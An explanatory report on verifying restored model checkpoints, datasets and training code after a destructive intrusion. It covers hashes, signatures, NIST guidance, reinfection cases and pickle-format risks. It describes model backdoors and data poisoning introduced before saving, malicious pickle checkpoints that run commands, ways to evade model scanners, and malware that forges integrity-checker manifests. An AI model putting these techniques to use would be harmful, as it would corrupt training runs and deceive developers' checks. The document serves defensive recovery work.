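# Verifying restored model checkpoints, datasets and training code after a destructive attack

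## What has to be trusted when an AI developer restores from backup?

After a destructive intrusion, in which an attacker deletes, wipes or encrypts systems and data, an AI developer restores from backup by replacing the lost files with saved copies. Besides the databases and software that an ordinary business would mostly need, a developer in the middle of training a large model has to recover the half-trained model, the text it was learning from and the programs that ran the training. The developer then has to decide whether it trusts all of this enough to continue.

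A developer restoring from backup has to trust two things about each file. The first is byte integrity, which means the restored file is identical, bit for bit, to the one the developer saved. The second is clean origin, which means an intruder had not already corrupted the file when the developer saved it. A backup system can work perfectly and still return a file that was corrupted before it was backed up.

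In *Rethinking Ransomware Protection Targets for AI Systems*, Min and Kwak (2026) argue that the usual response to ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays) deals only with byte integrity. They point out that a model file can pass every check on its contents and still misbehave on particular inputs because someone tampered with its training data. They add that the backups may also be compromised.

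### What a training run leaves on disk

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts a little at each step. A checkpoint is a saved state of a model in training. Developers save checkpoints frequently because large clusters often break down. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, where unexpected failures caused 419 of 466 interruptions in 54 days.

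A model can be used with its weights alone, but resuming its training also requires the state of the optimizer, the procedure that calculates how much to change each weight. Adam, the most common family of optimizers, keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients (the direction and size of the suggested changes) and another of their squares. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes the Allen Institute for AI's training software, whose checkpoints also hold step counters, the run's position in its dataset, the state of the random-number generator, the configuration and a list of the data. These additional items take up almost no space, but they also have to be trusted, because an intruder who changed only the recorded position in the dataset could make the resumed run skip or repeat part of its data.

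A checkpoint of a large model is almost always many files. The model does not fit on one GPU, so the training software divides the weights and optimizer state among many GPUs, which write their pieces, called shards, in parallel. PyTorch's widely used checkpointing tool saves at least one file per worker process, and each process normally uses one GPU (*Distributed Checkpoint*, 2022). *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports that one checkpoint of a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters split across 16 GPUs, contained 204 files: 172 for the weights, 16 for the optimizer state and 16 for settings and other metadata. A cluster of several thousand GPUs can write several thousand files each time it saves.

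Some systems save a full checkpoint only occasionally and save just the changes in between. Han and colleagues explain that the software recovers by loading the last full checkpoint and replaying the changes in order. Whether or not a system saves changes this way, the restored files must be complete and belong together. A genuine shard from one day could still be wrongly placed among the next day's shards. A careful developer therefore keeps a manifest, which lists every file in a checkpoint or dataset along with its fingerprint.

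The run also depends on things outside the checkpoint:

- the datasets, including the order in which the run reads them;
- the training code;
- the containers, which are packaged software environments that fix the version of every library the code uses;
- the configuration, meaning settings such as the learning rate and batch size;
- the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered fragments that the model reads.

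Damage to any of these can make a model malfunction even if its weights are intact. For instance, if an intruder swapped two entries in the tokenizer's table, the model would process one word as another. Min and Kwak also list the filters that screen a model's output. In *Becoming the trainer*, a report on IBM's authorized test attacks against clients, Hawkins adds the model registry, the catalogue from which a company picks the version to deploy.

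### Backups, hashes and signatures

A backup is a copy that survives the loss of the original. Checkpoints do not always qualify, because developers design checkpoint storage to withstand accidents. The system that Han and colleagues built keeps recent states in a machine's own memory and in a neighbouring machine's memory, and sends full copies to remote storage. This protects against a crashed program, a dead machine and a power cut to a whole rack. However, an intruder with administrator rights may be able to reach all three places. The remote copy is a backup against this intruder only if the cluster's own accounts cannot delete or overwrite it.

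A hash, or digest, is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits for a file of any size. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. The developer computes the hash when saving the file, computes it again after restoring, and compares the two. The comparison means little if the intruder could rewrite the recorded hash, which is why to keep manifests in a hash registry that nobody who controls the training systems can alter.

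A signature is a value that someone computes from a manifest using a private key, which is a secret number. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this private key signed this exact manifest. Unlike a hash alone, a signature therefore gives some evidence of who vouched for the files, though it doesn't show that the signer was right to vouch for them.

### A hypothetical run

Later sections also use this invented case. A developer plans a 100-day run to train a model of one trillion parameters and keeps one checkpoint a day. An intruder enters on day 40 and wipes the cluster on day 61, so the dwell time, the period between entry and discovery, is 21 days. The last checkpoint before the entry is from day 39, and the last before the wipe is from day 60. The developer may or may not be able to keep the 21 days of training between them.

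The size of these checkpoints follows from the number of bytes per parameter. Training software usually computes with 16-bit weights, at 2 bytes each. It also keeps a more precise 32-bit "master" copy of every weight, so that very small adjustments do not vanish in rounding, and stores Adam's two averages at the same precision. Han and colleagues add these up:

| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | For one trillion parameters |
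|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit master weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's two averages | 4 + 4 | 8 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

The 14 TB estimate assumes one common design. Tao and colleagues' software saves 12 bytes per parameter, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rate, or about 840 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters. Both figures exclude the 16-bit weights, which the software can recreate by rounding the master copy. Maurya and colleagues measured 25 GB of weights and 148 GB of optimizer state for their 13-billion-parameter model, or roughly 13 bytes per parameter in total.

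Each checkpoint is 14 TB, so the 21 from day 40 to day 60 total 294 TB, and all 60 total 840 TB. Hashing that much data is a large but routine job. It is much harder to find out whether the checkpoints contain the values that honest training would have produced.

### Three moments of tampering

An intruder can tamper with a checkpoint before the developer saves it, while it is in storage, or once the restore begins, and different checks apply at each stage.

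| When the intruder acts | In the hypothetical run | Checks that can address it |
|---|---|---|
| Before saving | On day 45 the intruder alters the training data, the code or the weights in memory, and the run saves the result as usual | Testing or inspecting the model; repeating part of the training; comparing data and code with independent copies; provenance records |
| In storage | On day 50 the intruder replaces files in the day-39 checkpoint | Comparing hashes with values recorded at saving; verifying signatures |
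| During or after the restore | On day 65 something the intruder left on a rebuilt machine alters a good file on its way back, or just after someone checked it | Hashing again on a clean machine, immediately before loading |

Hashes work best against tampering in storage, which takes less access than one might expect. In one of Hawkins's scenarios, an attacker who could write to a company's cloud storage replaced a stored model, despite having read-only access to the service that catalogued it. The catalogue entry did not change, but comparing the file's hash with one recorded out of the attacker's reach would have exposed the swap.

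The same comparison fails if the tampering happens before the checkpoint is saved. Hawkins also describes changing a file in a code repository, after which the training environment fetched and ran the new version. If an intruder alters a run in this way, the training software computes the hash from a checkpoint that is already corrupted, so the hash will match in later checks, and a signature made at that point will also verify. A provenance record is a signed statement of the code, data, machine and earlier checkpoint from which a file was made. It can show which inputs to examine, provided the intruder did not control the machine that wrote it. Otherwise the developer has to examine the model itself, for example for a model backdoor (a change that makes it misbehave on a chosen trigger and act normally otherwise), or redo some of the work and compare the results.

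The last row of the table mostly concerns where and when a check takes place. A hash computed on a compromised machine is unreliable because an attacker who controls the machine can make the checking program report a match. Even an accurate check applies only to the moment it ran. The usual remedy is a clean recovery environment of newly built machines and accounts, cut off from the old network, where staff examine restored material before anyone uses it.

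The day-39 and day-60 checkpoints therefore carry different risks. The day-39 file has a clean origin if the intruder really arrived on day 40, but the intruder may have had access to it during its three weeks in storage, so its byte integrity needs checking. The day-60 file was in storage for only a day before the wipe, and its bytes may well be exactly what the cluster saved. But by then the intruder had been able to reach the cluster for nearly three weeks and could have tampered with the checkpoint before it was saved.

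Each day's training starts from the previous day's weights, so a change made on day 45 can persist in every checkpoint up to day 60, and training on clean data from day 46 onwards would not reliably remove it. Investigators estimate the entry date largely from logs, which the intruder may have edited or destroyed. If the intruder actually got in on day 33, the day-39 checkpoint can no longer be presumed clean.

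### What NIST asks for

The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (NIST, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a voluntary list of outcomes that leaves the methods to each organization. Two of the outcomes apply directly to restoring from backup. The organization verifies the integrity of its backups before restoring from them (RC.RP-03), then verifies what it has restored and confirms that systems are running normally (RC.RP-05).

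Cloudaware's *RC.RP-03*, a software vendor's reference page, gives NIST's example of checking for file corruption and "indicators of compromise", which are traces left by an intruder. For restored systems, Cloudaware's *RC.RP-05* gives a similar search and adds a check that the organization has fixed the root cause of the incident before the systems return to production. NIST's *Data Integrity*, an older guide to destructive attacks, says that recovered data must be accurate, complete and free of malware. These checks work well for documents and software but less well for model weights, since a backdoored model can be complete and contain no malware in the ordinary sense.

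NIST is adapting its Cybersecurity Framework to AI in IR 8596. The latest text is still the preliminary draft of December 2025, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). In November 2026, NIST was still reviewing comments, according to its project page, which used the project's new name, *Cyber SI Profile* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence").

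For RC.RP-03, the draft adds that organizations should test backups of models and datasets for drift and for poisoning, meaning deliberate corruption of what a model learns from. For RC.RP-05, it adds checking restored models and training data for "residual poisoning" and confirming that performance is back to its expected level. These additions address whether the backup was clean in the first place, which the general framework does not do explicitly. But both are in the column on using AI for cyber defence, and the performance check is written for systems such as intrusion detectors. In the column on securing AI systems, where a developer restoring its own model would look, the entry for RC.RP-05 says only that standard cybersecurity practices apply. A developer could still follow the stricter advice, but the draft names no particular test for poisoning and refers readers to other documents.

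Megas and colleagues are more direct about preparation. They advise keeping protected and regularly tested backups of validated model versions, clean training datasets and configuration files, and this time the advice also appears in the column on securing AI systems. They add that a simple incident may need only a restore from backup, while a harder one may require returning to an older version and the worst may require complete retraining. For the hypothetical developer, these options mean resuming from day 60, going back to day 39, or starting again from day 1.

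## How does an intruder return after a restore?

Restoring any checkpoint achieves little if the intruder can still get into the rebuilt systems. Security companies call such a return reinfection, and people often assume it came from the backup. Only the first of the two cases below clearly fits that explanation, although they look alike at first. Both reports come from companies that sell the monitoring that caught the problem, so they also serve as advertising.

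At-Bay's *Malware in the Backups* describes a finance or insurance company that had recovered from a breach and considered the matter closed. Later, a routine job began restoring files to staff workstations. One was a Word document from the original breach, with macros (small embedded programs) designed to download malware. At-Bay's analysts stopped the restore, found the same document in the backup store and deleted both copies. Nobody had checked the backups for malware during the first recovery.

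ThreatDown's *Understanding ransomware reinfection* describes a customer of the security company Malwarebytes that was hit by ransomware on 23 November 2022. The customer refused to pay and rebuilt its systems completely from backup. On 9 December it installed Malwarebytes's software, which immediately detected more ransomware. Four days later the original ransomware, from a gang called Royal, reappeared. Analysts then found that the intruders controlled two administrator accounts and a domain controller, the server that decides who may log in across a Windows network. Some files from the first attack may have come back with the backup, but the intruders could have returned without them by using the accounts and the domain controller. The customer changed every password in the company and rebuilt the domain controller.

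An intruder can return by any of four routes, and each needs a different remedy.

| Route | What the intruder still has | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files in the backup | A file or setting that the restore puts back | Examining restored material before anything can run it |
| Stolen credentials | A password, key or login session that still works | Cancelling the old credentials and issuing new ones |
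| The original entry point | The weakness that let the intruder in | Finding and fixing that weakness |
| Surviving implants | Code in firmware, or on a device that nobody rebuilt | Reinstalling from trusted media, or replacing the device |

### Malicious files inside the backup

During the dwell time, the intruder leaves a file on a system, and the next scheduled backup copies it. When the defenders wipe the system and restore it from that backup, the file comes back. The file then has to run, which can happen when a person opens it or when the operating system starts it automatically at boot. Restoring a whole machine is riskier than restoring only its data, because it also brings back the startup programs and scheduled tasks. Some model files can also run code when a program loads them, which the next section covers.

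The best-documented case involves Barracuda Networks' Email Security Gateway, an appliance that filters a company's mail. *Chinese Espionage Operations Targeting The Visibility Gap* (2024), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, describes how a suspected Chinese espionage group, which Mandiant calls UNC4841, broke into these appliances and prepared for the clean-up. About a week after Barracuda first announced the attacks in May 2023, the group began installing a backdoor in the database that held each appliance's settings. The group sped up the installations once Barracuda announced plans to replace the affected devices.

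CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, analysed samples of the backdoor and found that it was an instruction the database would carry out automatically. If a customer exported the settings from an infected appliance and imported them into a new one, the backdoor was copied too and infected the new appliance. Mandiant observed this only in a small number of cases. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack* (2023), intruders compromised about 5% of all appliances, and Mandiant found this backdoor on about 2.64% of those. That is roughly one appliance in 750, and fewer still passed the backdoor on to a replacement.

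Even so, the case matters for an AI developer because the harmful file was a configuration backup, which administrators tend to treat as harmless settings. A training cluster has many files like this, including job schedules and container definitions, and some contain commands that the cluster runs.

Intruders also destroy backups. MITRE's *Inhibit System Recovery*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists dozens of malware families and groups that delete backups or switch off recovery features. The entry covers only this kind of sabotage, so it can't be used to judge how rare planted files are. But a criminal who wants a ransom has an obvious reason to destroy a backup, while planting something in it mainly helps an intruder who wants to come back.

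### Stolen credentials

An intruder with a working password can return without malware. While inside, the intruder copies passwords, access keys and session cookies (the tokens that keep a user logged in), and these still work after the defenders wipe and restore the machines. A restore can even make stolen passwords work again after staff have changed them. If the hypothetical developer returns its account server to day 39, every password goes back to its day-39 value, including any that staff changed after discovering the break-in.

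*Ransomware reinfections on the rise* (Kleczynski, 2023), by the chief executive of Malwarebytes, describes an attack on a small contractor in Alberta, Canada. In November 2022 someone used a privileged account to extract credentials, and ransomware encrypted the company's systems a day later. After the clean-up, security experts advised the company to reset all its passwords and to require a second factor, such as a code from a phone, for remote access and email. The company reset most of the passwords but did not add the second factor. Ransomware struck again 47 days after the first attack. Kleczynski does not trace the second login, but the sequence of events suggests that it used stolen credentials.

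Changing passwords in one place may not be enough, because one account can often give access to another. In another of Kleczynski's cases, criminals broke into a customer's Office 365 email and used it to reset the login for the customer's security software. The customer and Microsoft shut them out of the email, but the criminals kept using the security console to run commands and disable protections.

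Credential rotation means cancelling every credential the intruder might have copied and issuing a new one. There are usually more credentials to replace than there are staff. *Ivanti Connect Secure VPN Targeted in New Zero-Day Exploitation* (Wolfram, Murchie and colleagues, 2025) reports that intruders who broke into VPN gateways (devices through which remote staff reach a company's network) copied a database that could contain session cookies, keys for automated services and digital certificates. An AI developer would also have to replace the keys to its cloud storage, code repository and model registry, any key written into a configuration file or container, and any signing keys the intruder could have reached. Replacing signing keys raises further problems, which a later section covers.

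Security advice differs on when to reset credentials. *Ransomware attack*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends doing so right after disconnecting the infected machines. Kleczynski warns against resetting them before confirming that all systems are clear, since the intruder may use other credentials or create new ones. Both can be right, because an early reset is still useful once the network is cut off and the intruder can do less with stolen credentials. The developer should then reset everything again from newly built machines, because an intruder still present on an old laptop could capture the new password as someone typed it.

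Active Directory, the service that manages accounts on Windows networks, uses a secret key to issue the "tickets" that prove a user has logged in. An intruder with that key can forge a ticket for any user, whatever the user's password. Administrators also have to change this key, and they have to do it twice because the system still accepts the previous key after the first change.

### The original entry point

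If the intruder got in through a flaw in internet-facing software, restoring that software from backup also restores the flaw. Restoring a backup that predates a security update can even reopen a weakness that the developer had already fixed.

The NCSC, as quoted by the security company Binary Defense, has described an organization that paid a ransom of a little under £6.5 million and recovered its files with the attackers' decryption tool. The organization did not try to find out how the attackers had got in. Less than two weeks later, the same attacker encrypted its files again using the same mechanism, and the organization paid again. *A company was victim of the same ransomware twice*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), also attributes the second attack to this failure to investigate. The case is sometimes useful as a warning about recovery in general, but it is not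 evidence about infected backups, because the organization did not restore from any.

Finding the entry point depends on logs, and competent intruders delete them. In the attacks that Wolfram and colleagues investigated, the intruders stopped the gateways from sending logs elsewhere, then removed selected entries from the logs stored on the gateways. If the hypothetical developer cannot find out how the intruder got in on day 40, it should assume that the route is still open. It can keep the rebuilt systems off the internet and give staff a different way to reach them, though this would not stop an intruder who had used an employee's access.

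### Implants that survive reinstallation

Reinstalling an operating system replaces what is on a machine's disk, but usually not its firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system starts. It also leaves other machines on the network unchanged. An intruder can therefore put an implant in firmware, or on a device that the defenders are unlikely to rebuild, and wait for the restored systems to reconnect.

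Ransomware hit the Colorado Department of Transportation's computers on 21 February 2018. ENR's *Colorado DOT Hit by Two Ransomware Attacks Within a Week* reports that staff had nearly 20% of the affected machines running again when a second attack locked them on 1 March. A state spokeswoman said the malware had changed and reinfected computers that staff had cleaned, according to Chuang's *Ransomware Strikes Colorado's Transportation Department for a Second Time*.

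The second attack is much more likely to have come through backdoors than from infected backups, judging by the U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of the state's findings, *CDOT Cyber Incident After-Action Report* (2019). The attackers had set up persistent backdoors on a couple of outdated systems whose vendor no longer issued security updates. The backups were on a separate part of the network that the attackers could not reach, and they were a large part of the state's reason for not paying. The summary does not trace the second attack to the backdoors step by step.

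More capable intruders choose devices that defenders cannot easily inspect. Mandiant describes another suspected Chinese group that put backdoors in hypervisors, the software that runs several virtual machines on one physical server. The group could then send commands to the virtual machines, and common network-monitoring tools would not show the traffic unless specially configured. If a defender deleted an infected virtual machine and built a clean one on the same server, the group could send commands to the new one too.

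### What the reinfection surveys count

Two survey figures add little to these cases because neither measures how often backups reinfect a network. Kleczynski cites a 2022 report by Cybereason, another security vendor, in which 81% of ransomware victims who paid suffered a second attack. That figure leaves out victims who restored from backup without paying, and it includes second attacks by any route. DIGIT cites another Cybereason result, that only 47% of those who paid recovered their data and services uncorrupted.

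### The dispute over Ivanti's integrity checker

Ivanti, a software company, supplied the Integrity Checker Tool to help defenders learn whether its Connect Secure VPN gateways are clean. The tool compares the files on a gateway with a manifest of expected hashes, as a developer would with a restored checkpoint. One version runs on the gateway itself, and Ivanti also offers an external version.

CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* (February 2024) reported that the internal and external versions of Ivanti's Integrity Checker Tool had both missed real break-ins. CISA's investigators found web shells (small programs that let an intruder send commands through a web page) on gateways where the tool had reported no mismatched files. Intruders had also overwritten files and changed timestamps so that a later scan would find a clean device. CISA then showed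 in its laboratory that an intruder might keep full control of a gateway through a factory reset. It advised defenders to assume that a sophisticated intruder could be lying dormant on a reset device.

Ivanti replied that nobody had seen the laboratory technique in a real attack. It believed that an intruder who tried it remotely would lose the connection, and it knew of no intruder who had kept access after a customer installed the updates and carried out the reset. Mandiant's evidence at the time supported this. Mandiant reported seeing a few attempts to survive factory resets and upgrades, but none had yet succeeded.

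Ivanti and CISA disagreed less about the checker than their tone suggests. Ivanti defended it as useful alongside continuous monitoring, but acknowledged that it takes a snapshot and may miss an intruder who has returned the device to a clean state. It also told some customers with virtual appliances to install a new build instead of using the factory reset, which had not worked consistently on those appliances. CISA had evidence from real incidents that the checker could fail, but only laboratory evidence that an intruder could survive a reset.

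Real attackers soon went further in a new series of break-ins that began in December 2024, which Wolfram and colleagues investigated. One piece of malware blocked upgrades while showing administrators a fake progress display. It also replaced the expected hashes in the manifest with the hashes of the altered files. Another let the upgrade go ahead but copied itself into the new version, then signed the altered manifest with a new key and put the matching public key next to it. CISA's *MAR-25993211-r1.v1 Ivanti Connect Secure (RESURGE)* describes related malware from a critical-infrastructure operator's gateway. This malware could change the checker's code so that it stopped counting mismatches, and could alter the files the device uses to start up.

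These findings show malware surviving upgrades, which is easier than surviving a factory reset, so they do not settle that part of the dispute. They do show why the machine doing the checking must be trustworthy. An intruder who controls it can change the files, the expected hashes, the public key or the checking program. Yet Wolfram and colleagues report that Ivanti and its customers discovered the new break-ins partly because the checker raised warnings. Warnings from a suspect machine are therefore worth investigating, even though a clean result is only weak evidence that the machine is clean.

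CISA advises VPN buyers that customers should be able to restore a device from trusted media. If the software on the device can modify the tool that validates it, the only other way to establish trust is to return the device to its manufacturer. The hypothetical developer would therefore check the restored checkpoints in a clean recovery environment, using a manifest and public key that also come from outside the old network.

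### Cleaning in place or rebuilding

Cleaning in place means finding and removing what the intruder left while keeping the existing installation. It is quicker than rebuilding and sometimes enough. At-Bay's analysts removed one document from two places, and the client's business was not interrupted. Cleaning can also preserve evidence that a hurried rebuild would destroy. Kleczynski warns that acting on affected machines before investigators have copied their memory can lose that evidence and alert the intruder. Rebuilding also may not remove the intruder. In the Royal case, the customer had rebuilt everything from backup, but the intruders still controlled its domain controller.

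To clean a system, the defender has to find everything the intruder left. Another of Kleczynski's customers noticed a program repeatedly trying to contact a website, deleted the file it was running and thought the problem was solved. The attempts began again the next day because the intruder had also left scheduled tasks. Skilled intruders also adapt during the clean-up. Mandiant reported that when Barracuda released patches to remove UNC4841 from its appliances, the group quickly altered its malware in response.

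In June 2023 Barracuda told customers to replace every compromised appliance, whatever updates they had installed, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Barracuda Networks' Email Security Gateway* (2023). Customers whose appliances showed no compromise could keep them and check that they were up to date. In TechTarget's *Chinese nation state actor behind Barracuda ESG attacks*, Austin Larsen of Mandiant explains why Barracuda did not just reinstall the software from each appliance's recovery partition, a reserved part of its disk. He cites the group's sophistication and the lack of "full visibility into all compromised appliances". The partition was also on a device that the intruders had controlled, which made it a poor source for a clean installation.

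People disagreed about whether Barracuda's patch had worked. SecurityWeek reported that the FBI called the fixes ineffective, while Mandiant had found no newly compromised appliances since the patch came out. Barracuda's security chief told Cybersecurity Dive that the patch fully fixed the flaw and that the company recommended replacement out of caution. Much of this disagreement goes away once one recognizes that a patch can close the entry point without removing an intruder who is already inside. Replacing the appliance also didn't protect the few customers who imported infected settings into the new one.

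In the hypothetical run, the intruder had 21 days inside and enough control to wipe the cluster, so rebuilding is the better default, especially for the account servers and any machine from which staff administered the cluster. Most of the GPU servers probably install their software automatically from a standard image, so reinstalling them takes fairly little work once the developer trusts the image. Cleaning in place makes more sense for systems that the intruder probably never controlled, provided the evidence for this comes from logs stored elsewhere. Rebuilding the weights, however, would require repeating the training.

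### A clean recovery environment and the order of rebuilding

Staff bring restored material into the clean recovery environment through a controlled transfer and release it only when they are satisfied with it. They do not log in with old accounts or from old laptops. The environment also needs its own cloud account, because an intruder who administers the old one may be able to delete anything in it. MITRE reports that the group Storm-0501 deleted snapshots, storage accounts and backup services in Microsoft's cloud, and recommends copying backups to other accounts or regions. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* also reports that attackers increasingly target the mechanisms companies use to recover.

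A developer should keep network diagrams, installation media and recovery instructions offline. Colorado's responders had to redraw their network diagrams from memory because the ransomware had encrypted the originals, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. The developer also needs a way for staff to communicate outside the company's network, since an intruder who can read their messages will know their plans.

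Rebuilding should start with hardware and firmware, because everything else depends on them. A GPU server contains several small computers besides its main processor, including a management controller that can restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. The developer should install firmware from the manufacturer using a method that does not rely on the existing firmware's own reports, because the fake Ivanti upgrades show that a progress display is not evidence that an upgrade took place. Switches, VPN gateways and hypervisors belong in this first stage too. The cases described above involve network appliances and hypervisors, not the firmware of GPU servers, so how thoroughly to check thousands of servers depends on how capable the intruder seems to have been. A developer that cannot check them all could begin with a few new machines, which are enough to examine backups while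 work on the cluster continues.

After securing the hardware, the developer creates new account servers, administrator accounts, access keys and certificates. If the developer created them earlier, an implant could steal the new credentials as soon as they existed. Creating a new account system and adding people one at a time is safer than restoring the old one, which may contain accounts the intruder made. SecurityWeek reports that Mandiant found such accounts on about 5% of the affected Barracuda appliances. CISA says that removing malicious administrator accounts may not be enough, because the intruder may have set up other ways to return.

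The build systems, which turn source code into the programs and containers that run on the cluster, should come next. A compromised build system can insert a backdoor into every program it produces, even when the source code is clean. The developer therefore installs new build machines, gives them new credentials and rebuilds the training software on them instead of copying the old containers. The developer still has to check the source code.

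The datasets and checkpoints come last and can stay in read-only storage until the earlier stages are complete. The first machine to open them should have no access to the new accounts or the internet, so that if a file runs code when opened, the harm stays on a machine the developer can erase.

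## Can a saved model or dataset run code when it is opened?

Some saved models and datasets can run code when they are opened. The main example is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which PyTorch has long used for checkpoints. A pickle file contains instructions that the computer carries out while loading it, so an intruder who can edit the file can add their own. Other formats hold only numbers and text. The developer needs to know which formats its backups use before anyone opens them.

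### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle saves a complicated object, such as a table of named weights with its optimizer settings, as a list of steps for rebuilding it. When the file is loaded, a small interpreter inside Python follows the steps in order. Some steps call a function that the file names, using inputs from the file. Legitimate checkpoints need this because rebuilding a tensor (the grid of numbers in which PyTorch holds weights) takes a function call. But unless loading is restricted, the file can name almost any function on the machine, including ones that run operating-system commands. Python's official *pickle* documentation warns against loading pickle data "that could have been tampered with", which after an intrusion includes every pickle file the intruder could access.

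Only a small part of a checkpoint is pickle. PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* explains that a checkpoint file is normally a ZIP archive containing one pickle file, which describes the tensors, and separate files of raw numbers. Nearly all of the hypothetical developer's 14 TB is therefore raw numbers.

An implant in the pickle part does nothing until someone loads the file. Suppose the intruder adds instructions to the day-39 checkpoint on day 50. Nobody notices, because a crashed run resumes from its latest checkpoint, not one from 11 days earlier. After the wipe on day 61, the developer decides that day 39 is the last clean date and loads that checkpoint on its rebuilt cluster. The added instructions run with the permissions of whoever loaded the file and can use any new credentials on that machine. The rest of the checkpoint can then load normally.

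A hash comparison could catch this tampering in storage, but not instructions that altered checkpointing software had added before each save.

In the model swap that Hawkins describes, the replacement was a pickle file that gave the attacker remote control of the machine where the company deployed the model. The instructions in a pickle file can also target the model itself. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a technique called Sleepy Pickle, in which a pickle file that isn't a model corrupts models on the machine. The developer should therefore be as careful with a small pickle file of cached data as with a checkpoint.

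### Formats that hold only data

Safetensors, a format from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, stores no instructions. According to the specification, Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file starts with a number giving the size of its header. The header is structured text listing each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. It can also hold free-form notes, but only as text. The header cannot exceed 100 MB, and the listed tensors must account for every byte after it, so that no one can hide a second kind of file in the gaps.

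The security audit by Trail of Bits (2023) found weaknesses in how safetensors checked tensor sizes and handled malformed headers. EleutherAI, which co-commissioned the audit, reports in *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* that the audit found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. The audit also found that the utility for converting PyTorch files could run an attacker's code. That risk comes from the old pickle file, which the utility has to open before it can write the new one.

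Safetensors has since become the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face's platform, and its developers are working with the PyTorch team to use it inside PyTorch, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). PyTorch 2.8 added safetensors support to its distributed checkpointing tool, so developers can save the weights of future runs without pickle, though this doesn't help with checkpoints already in the backup store.

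A model file made of readable text can still run code when it is opened. Keras, another machine-learning toolkit, can save a whole model as a structured text description plus weights, and its "safe mode" is meant to block embedded code. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six previously unknown flaws in loading tools that advertised security features, including Keras's safe mode. Each flaw let a model file run arbitrary code. These tools are hard to secure because they rebuild a complete working model from its description, which involves finding and calling functions, much as pickle does. Safetensors avoids this by storing only the tensors, so the developer has to supply the model's code separately.

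### Weights-only loading and its flaws

PyTorch can also load a pickle checkpoint in a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, which permits only the functions needed for tensors and a few simple types and blocks imports of other software. PyTorch made this mode the default in version 2.6.

In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a malicious checkpoint could run commands even with weights-only loading switched on, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. The researcher who reported the flaw pointed out, in a description OSV reproduces, that PyTorch's documentation had called this way of loading safe. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw.

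A second flaw, made public in January 2026, was that the restricted loader did not properly check some pickle instructions, or whether the amount of data in the file matched the amount declared. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) explains that a malicious file could exploit this flaw to corrupt the program's memory and potentially run code. PyTorch fixed the flaw in version 2.10, but its documentation still warns that memory corruption might be possible.

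These flaws matter in a restore because restoring old checkpoints often brings back old software too. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, which are packaged in two releases of the Debian operating system, as vulnerable to the second flaw. The developer should install a current version of PyTorch on the recovery machine, even if the original run used an older one. Version 2.15 came out in October 2026.

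The restricted loader also depends on the software around it. Pickle refers to functions by name, so the loader can check that a name is on its permitted list but not that the function behind it is genuine. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) altered a standard Python component whose name was on the list, then infected 1,000 models with code that used it. Weights-only loading stopped only 39 of them. The attack works only if the victim has installed the altered component. That is hard for a stranger sharing a model online to arrange, but an intruder with three weeks inside the cluster could have altered the component in the developer's own containers.

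Some checkpoints will not open in weights-only mode. *PickleBall* (2025) found such models in 15.4% of a sample of public pickle repositories, though the proportion may be quite different for one developer's checkpoints. PyTorch recommends switching the restriction off for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object instead of just its tensors, but in its error message it limits this advice to files from a trusted source. A developer recovering from an intrusion can't assume that their checkpoints meet that condition.

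### What file scanners catch

A scanner examines a model file for signs of malicious code, usually without loading it. Many scanners check the file against a list of dangerous functions, so they miss dangerous functions that are not on the list.

In early 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the platform's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged. It called the technique "nullifAI". The scanner probably missed the models because they used an unusual compression format, but their pickle files were also broken partway through. To test the effect of a broken file separately, ReversingLabs made a harmless pickle file that created a text file, then added an error near its end. Picklescan stopped with an error and gave no warning about the dangerous functions. Python carried out the instructions one at a time, so it had already created the text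 file when it reached the error. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report and changed Picklescan to handle broken files.

Later tests found much larger gaps. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) identified 22 routes by which software loads pickle-based models. The best of four scanners covered three of them, and those only partly. Pradhan and colleagues tested five tools on 3,000 models with planted code and 3,000 harmless ones:

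| Tool | Method | Planted models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Searches for forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | Searches for forbidden functions | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | Analyses the instructions and checks them against permitted functions | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only loading | Blocks functions that are not on its list | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the model and watches what it does | 2,681 | 0 |

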